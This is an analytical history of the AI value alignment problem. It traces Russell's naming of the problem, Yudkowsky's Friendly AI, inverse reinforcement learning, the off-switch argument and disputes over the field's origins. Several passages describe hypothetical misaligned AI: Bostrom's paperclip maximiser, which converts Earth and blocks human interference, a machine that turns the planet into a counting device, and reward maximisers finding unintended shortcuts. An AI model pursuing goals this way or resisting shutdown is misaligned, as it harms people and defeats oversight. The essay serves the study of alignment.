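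Her behaviour doesn't show why she likes the park. She may enjoy the trees or dislike the traffic, and these explanations lead to different predictions for a day when the road is closed to cars. Even a reward of zero for everything fits what she did, because someone who doesn't care which way she goes might take any route. The designers therefore have to assume that some explanations are more plausible than others. They also have to assume that people mostly do what they want, which isn't true of a smoker who is trying to quit.

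In an essay for the website Edge, Russell later proposed the method as a way to make machines safe, which he and Ng had not done. He described a household robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning and learns when coffee is desirable. The robot learns to help its owner get what the owner values, without coming to want coffee itself. Russell admitted that people are "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed", so he did not expect this to be easy in practice.

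### Friendly AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer with no university post, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. His *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) defined its subject as producing "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make plans in the real world. According to Burden, Yudkowsky wanted such a system to make becoming more friendly its main goal and to correct its idea of friendliness as it gained experience. Samuel's checkers program did not learn about its aim in this way, because Samuel had kept piece advantage outside the learning.

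Yudkowsky then proposed that a powerful AI should act on what he called coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". For example, if villagers voted for a dam without knowing that it would flood their homes, the AI would go by how they would have voted had they known. It would act only where people's improved wishes agreed. Burden points out that Yudkowsky left open how much agreement was necessary, and that he offered the idea as a design philosophy, not a blueprint.

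The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, made the danger of a badly chosen goal widely known. In his best-known example, a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory. It prevents people from interfering because interference would reduce output. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* drew attention to the subject from the press and well-known figures in technology.

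### Who named it

In *Of myths and moonshine*, a short essay posted on Edge on 14 November, Russell (2014) wrote that the main concern was that machines might become very good at making decisions for an objective that does not match human values, not that they might become conscious and evil. He wrote that people would have to solve "the value alignment problem" even for fairly unintelligent systems that work around humans. He wanted work on this problem to be a normal part of AI research, as plasma containment is in nuclear fusion research.

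Russell also gave a mathematical reason why leaving something out of an objective can be so harmful. If the objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose an airline uses a program to set timetables that maximise the share of flights arriving on time. A longer scheduled flight time always makes a late arrival less likely, so the program schedules six hours for a one-hour flight. Passengers care about the length of the journey, but the objective doesn't include it.

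Yudkowsky's institute had by then become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A member of its staff later recalled that Russell suggested the term "alignment" to MIRI in 2014, before anyone was using it publicly. According to a longer account from the institute, Russell and MIRI both wanted to replace "the Friendly AI problem" and disliked Bostrom's phrase "the control problem", and Russell proposed "the alignment problem" in conversation. This account comes from a conversation with Yudkowsky years later. His colleague Nate Soares skimmed it and said it did not quite match his own memory.

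However, someone who asked Russell about this at a public event reported that he denied coining the name. Both reports could be true, because he could have suggested the term without inventing it.

The drafts of MIRI's research agenda support the date. They still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 but had changed to "aligned AI" by 20 November. Russell's essay appeared between these dates, so the staff could as easily have taken the term from the essay as from a conversation. They had already used the word descriptively, in the phrase "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers", before adopting it as a name.

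The phrase "value alignment" was at least twelve years old by then. It appears in the title of Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter's *User-agent value alignment* (2002), a paper from *Safe Learning Agents*, a symposium held that year by AAAI, the main American AI association. Shapiro and Shachter started from what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which a principal, such as a homeowner, wants an agent, such as a builder, to act in the principal's interest, but the agent has other interests. They considered cases where the agent is a machine that can't perceive everything its user cares about. For instance, a passenger may want a relaxing drive, but the car can measure only speed and distance. They proved that it is always possible to create the conditions for trust between user and machine.

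This is recognisably the same problem, but few researchers noticed the paper, which had 18 citations by one later count. Russell may have picked up the phrase from it, though no evidence shows that he had read it. He may equally have thought of it himself, since "align" is an ordinary word. *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment*, a 2025 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reports that sociologists were writing in 1976 about how people bring their conduct into "alignment" with their culture. The post credits the AI usage to Yudkowsky's circle, but it cites a talk he gave in 2016, two years after Russell's essay. Judging by the dates, Russell turned an existing phrase into the name of a research problem, and MIRI did most to spread the shorter form.

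MIRI dropped the word "value" because its staff did not want people to think that teaching a machine values was the whole problem. They used "alignment" to cover ways of limiting what a machine can do as well, while Russell was mainly concerned with the machine's objective. Paul Christiano used "AI alignment" more narrowly, to mean getting an AI to try to do what its user wants. A newsletter and an online forum adopted the term in 2018, and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* followed in 2020. Russell often preferred other names, such as "provably beneficial AI", and put "the problem of control" in the subtitle of his 2019 book.

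The research grew quickly once it had a name. Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) reports that in January 2015 Russell drafted an open letter calling for more work on making AI "robust and beneficial", and that thousands of people signed it. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that publication began in earnest around 2015. But the review generally kept papers from its database search only if they tried to define value alignment, so it was likely to exclude work done under other names. The 2015 date is therefore probably a better guide to when the name came into use than to when research on the problem began.

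### Wiener's purpose and later definitions

Wiener wanted the purpose put into a machine to be "the purpose which we really desire". Hu (2026), in *Value Alignment*, a lecture for a Stanford course, defines the problem in almost the same way, as designing AI agents that do "what we really want them to do". Despite the similar wording, there are several differences between Wiener and current researchers, who also differ from one another.

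Writers differed on whose values count. Wiener's "we" left this open. Russell's 2014 essay referred to the values of the human race. In December 2014, MIRI called a system aligned if it reliably pursued "beneficial goals", but by July 2016 it used the word for systems aligned with the interests of their operators. *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem* (2017) reports that AI researchers, when pressed, typically meant the user's values, and that these were really just preferences. Serving the user can conflict with serving everyone else. A landlord's program that quietly turns away tenants with children is aligned with its user but harms the tenants.

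Even for a single user, "what we really want" has several meanings. Hu distinguishes what people intend, what they prefer and what is in their best interest. Someone who shows a chatbot a bad novel may prefer praise, although honest criticism would serve them better. Hu adds a fourth meaning, doing what is morally right, because the first three consider only the user. Wiener's examples did not require these distinctions. The father with the monkey's paw intends to get the money and keep his son alive, prefers that outcome and would benefit from it.

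Another difference is whether people state the purpose or the machine learns it. Wiener wrote in 1960 of a purpose that people "put into" the machine, though he later suggested that an expert could teach a translation machine by correcting it. Russell wanted to avoid giving the machine a fixed objective. In a 2016 talk, *AI: The Story So Far*, he proposed that a robot should aim only to realise human values, should start out uncertain about what they are, and should learn about them mainly from human behaviour.

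Russell argued that this uncertainty gives the robot a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose, in an invented example, that the robot estimates a 70% chance that its plan is worth 10 points to its owner and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead regardless has an expected value of 7 − 3 = 4. Letting the owner stop a bad plan removes the loss and raises the expected value to 7. If the robot were certain that the plan was good, it would gain nothing by letting the owner intervene.

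Russell's proposal improves on Wiener's warning. Wiener told people to be sure of the purpose, but he gave the machine no reason to help when they were unsure. Russell's proposal still has the same limits as Wiener's human critic, because the owner has to recognise a bad plan in time to stop it.

Researchers also disagree about what to do when people's values conflict. Wiener hardly discussed this in 1960, while Yudkowsky's proposal depended on finding agreement. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell says that nobody he knows in the field believes in "a single universal set of human 'values'" to put into machines, although critics often assume that alignment means installing one. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) still argues that the field needs to move beyond static, singular ideas of values. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural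 Value Alignment Problem* (2026), LaCroix treats the problem as one of governance and asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. LaCroix uses the principal-agent framework, as Shapiro and Shachter did in 2002.

Many technical papers avoid these questions. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and recorded how each treated values:

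| Finding | Share of the 94 papers |
|---|---|
| Does not define or describe values | 79% |
| Uses preferences in place of values | 82% |
| Does not say which people's values it means | 91% |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% |
| Treats values as static | 53% |

In a typical paper, people or other AI models picked the better of two answers from a language model, and the researchers trained the model to produce more answers like the ones picked. Human raters have a large effect on the result, but most of the papers that used them did not report how many there were.

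These percentages probably overstate the case for the field as a whole. Smart and colleagues searched for work that cited four well-known papers, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, and people who cite such papers are likely to use preferences. Pairs of readers also disagreed fairly often on some questions, giving the same answer about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values and only 51% of the time on whether it treated them as static. The 91% figure is more reliable, with about 80% agreement. It is also the most worrying result, because a programmer can't work out from the phrase "human values" what to do when the landlord and the tenants disagree.

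### Did it begin with Wiener?

Writers on the field give at least three accounts of its origin. Berberich and Diepold (2018) write in *The Virtuous Machine* that Wiener had already described the value alignment problem in 1960. He certainly described something very close to it. But to show that the present field comes from him, someone would need evidence that its founders had read his article before they formulated the problem.

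The founders' own writings contain little sign of it. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote as lukeprog, was running Yudkowsky's institute when he compiled a timeline of early arguments in 2012. The timeline includes Butler, Turing, Good and several novels, but Wiener appears in neither the timeline nor its references. Muehlhauser added in a comment that he had hoped to find a good idea in the old literature that he had not met elsewhere, but had found none.

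Russell's slides for *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence* are undated, but they quote a 2014 article and seem to be earlier than those for his 2016 talk. Under the heading "Value misalignment", they mention the sorcerer's apprentice, King Midas and a genie's three wishes, but not Wiener. The 2016 slides include Wiener's sentence about purpose under the same heading. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) lists Wiener's article and a 1951 lecture by Turing alongside papers from MIRI.

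| Work | Wiener | Other people it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| lukeprog's timeline, 2012 | No | Good, Minsky, Bostrom, Yudkowsky |
| Russell's essay of November 2014 | No | Omohundro, Bostrom |
| Russell's earlier slides, undated | No | Good |
| Russell's 2016 talk | Yes | Turing |
| Berberich and Diepold, 2018 | Yes | Bostrom |
| Burden on early ideas, 2023 | No | Turing, Good, Vinge |
| *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, 2025 | Yes | Turing, Soares, Yudkowsky |

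The works in the table are consistent with researchers stating the problem for themselves before they adopted Wiener as a forerunner. This is the simpler explanation, but Russell could have known Wiener's argument for years without citing it, and the stories might also have reached him indirectly, for instance through Minsky.

### Did it begin with Yudkowsky and Bostrom?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to philosophers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Burden also names these two and dates the start of formal work to the 2000s. New papers still introduce the subject this way. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), a paper on where human values come from, opens with Bostrom's paperclip story and a similar one by Yudkowsky, then turns to the alignment problem and Russell's 2019 book.

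The evidence of influence is much better here. The 2009 edition of Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig discusses Friendly AI and cites a 2008 paper by Yudkowsky. Russell's 2014 essay refers to the "more substantial arguments" of Omohundro and Bostrom. CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) describes him as an adviser to the centre, which studies existential risk at Cambridge. Bostrom's institute, FHI, announced that Russell's essay described its own position. The essay supports that claim, although FHI had an incentive to present a famous researcher as an ally.

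This account also goes back to Good's work in the 1960s. According to Burden, Vinge drew heavily on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion in his 1993 essay on the "singularity", a point after which technological change becomes too fast to understand. Yudkowsky put that word in the name of his institute seven years later. Of the people who wrote about machine goals in the 1960s, Good therefore has the clearest influence on the present field. But people mainly passed on his argument about explosive progress, and much less his remarks on docility.

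The field also has sources other than Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Ng and Russell published on inverse reinforcement learning a year before *Creating Friendly AI*, and Shapiro and Shachter took their version of the problem from economics. McKinlay and colleagues found that the papers they reviewed often cited the ideas of Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote a book on building moral machines. Roytburg and Miller also describe a separate AI ethics community, which studies present harms such as biased decisions and asks whose interests an objective represents. They examined 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that about 83% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, so an origin story that suits one community may mean little to the other.

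### Did it begin with symbolic AI?

The third account is about the habit of thinking of a machine as having one explicit goal that somebody gives it. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) begins its history of machine alignment with symbolic AI, whose programs had explicitly defined goals but could not adapt. It then moves on to systems that maximise rewards and sometimes find unintended ways to get them. That order is reasonable for the techniques, but it doesn't show that anyone derived the alignment problem from the Advice Taker or the General Problem Solver.

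Other work finds the source of this habit outside AI. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) traces the practice of treating values as preferences to rational choice theory and statistical decision theory. Smart and colleagues also point to economics. Russell wrote in his second Edge essay that AI had followed operations research, statistics and economics in assuming that the utility function, the formula for how good an outcome is, comes from outside the system. Researchers can then blame bad decisions on the utility function and say that the AI did its job.

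There is also a technical reason to think decision theory mattered more than symbolic goals. Burden describes a version of Bostrom's story in which the machine only has to make a million paperclips and then shut down safely. It can never be completely certain of the count, so it keeps counting and has a reason to turn the planet into a counting machine. The General Problem Solver would have stopped at a million because it treated its records as correct. The disaster comes from maximising the probability of success, which the early symbolic programs did not do.

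The lack of citations is weaker evidence against this account than against the one about Wiener, because people rarely cite a source for a habit of thought. Russell mixes the traditions in the second essay, where he writes of "a utility function (or reward function, or goal)". Researchers who learned AI from its textbooks would have learned to think of a program as something with a goal, which may have made the problem easier to state. Some people also applied the symbolic approach directly to safety. The programme of the 2002 symposium where Shapiro and Shachter presented their paper also lists a paper titled "Safe Learning Agents? Logic-Based Agents!".

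But the habit was not unique to symbolic AI. Economists wrote about maximising utility long before computers existed, and Wiener, who did not work on symbolic AI, also imagined people putting a single purpose into a machine. Within symbolic AI, Simon argued in 1967 that a person may pursue several aims at once without any of them being "the goal".
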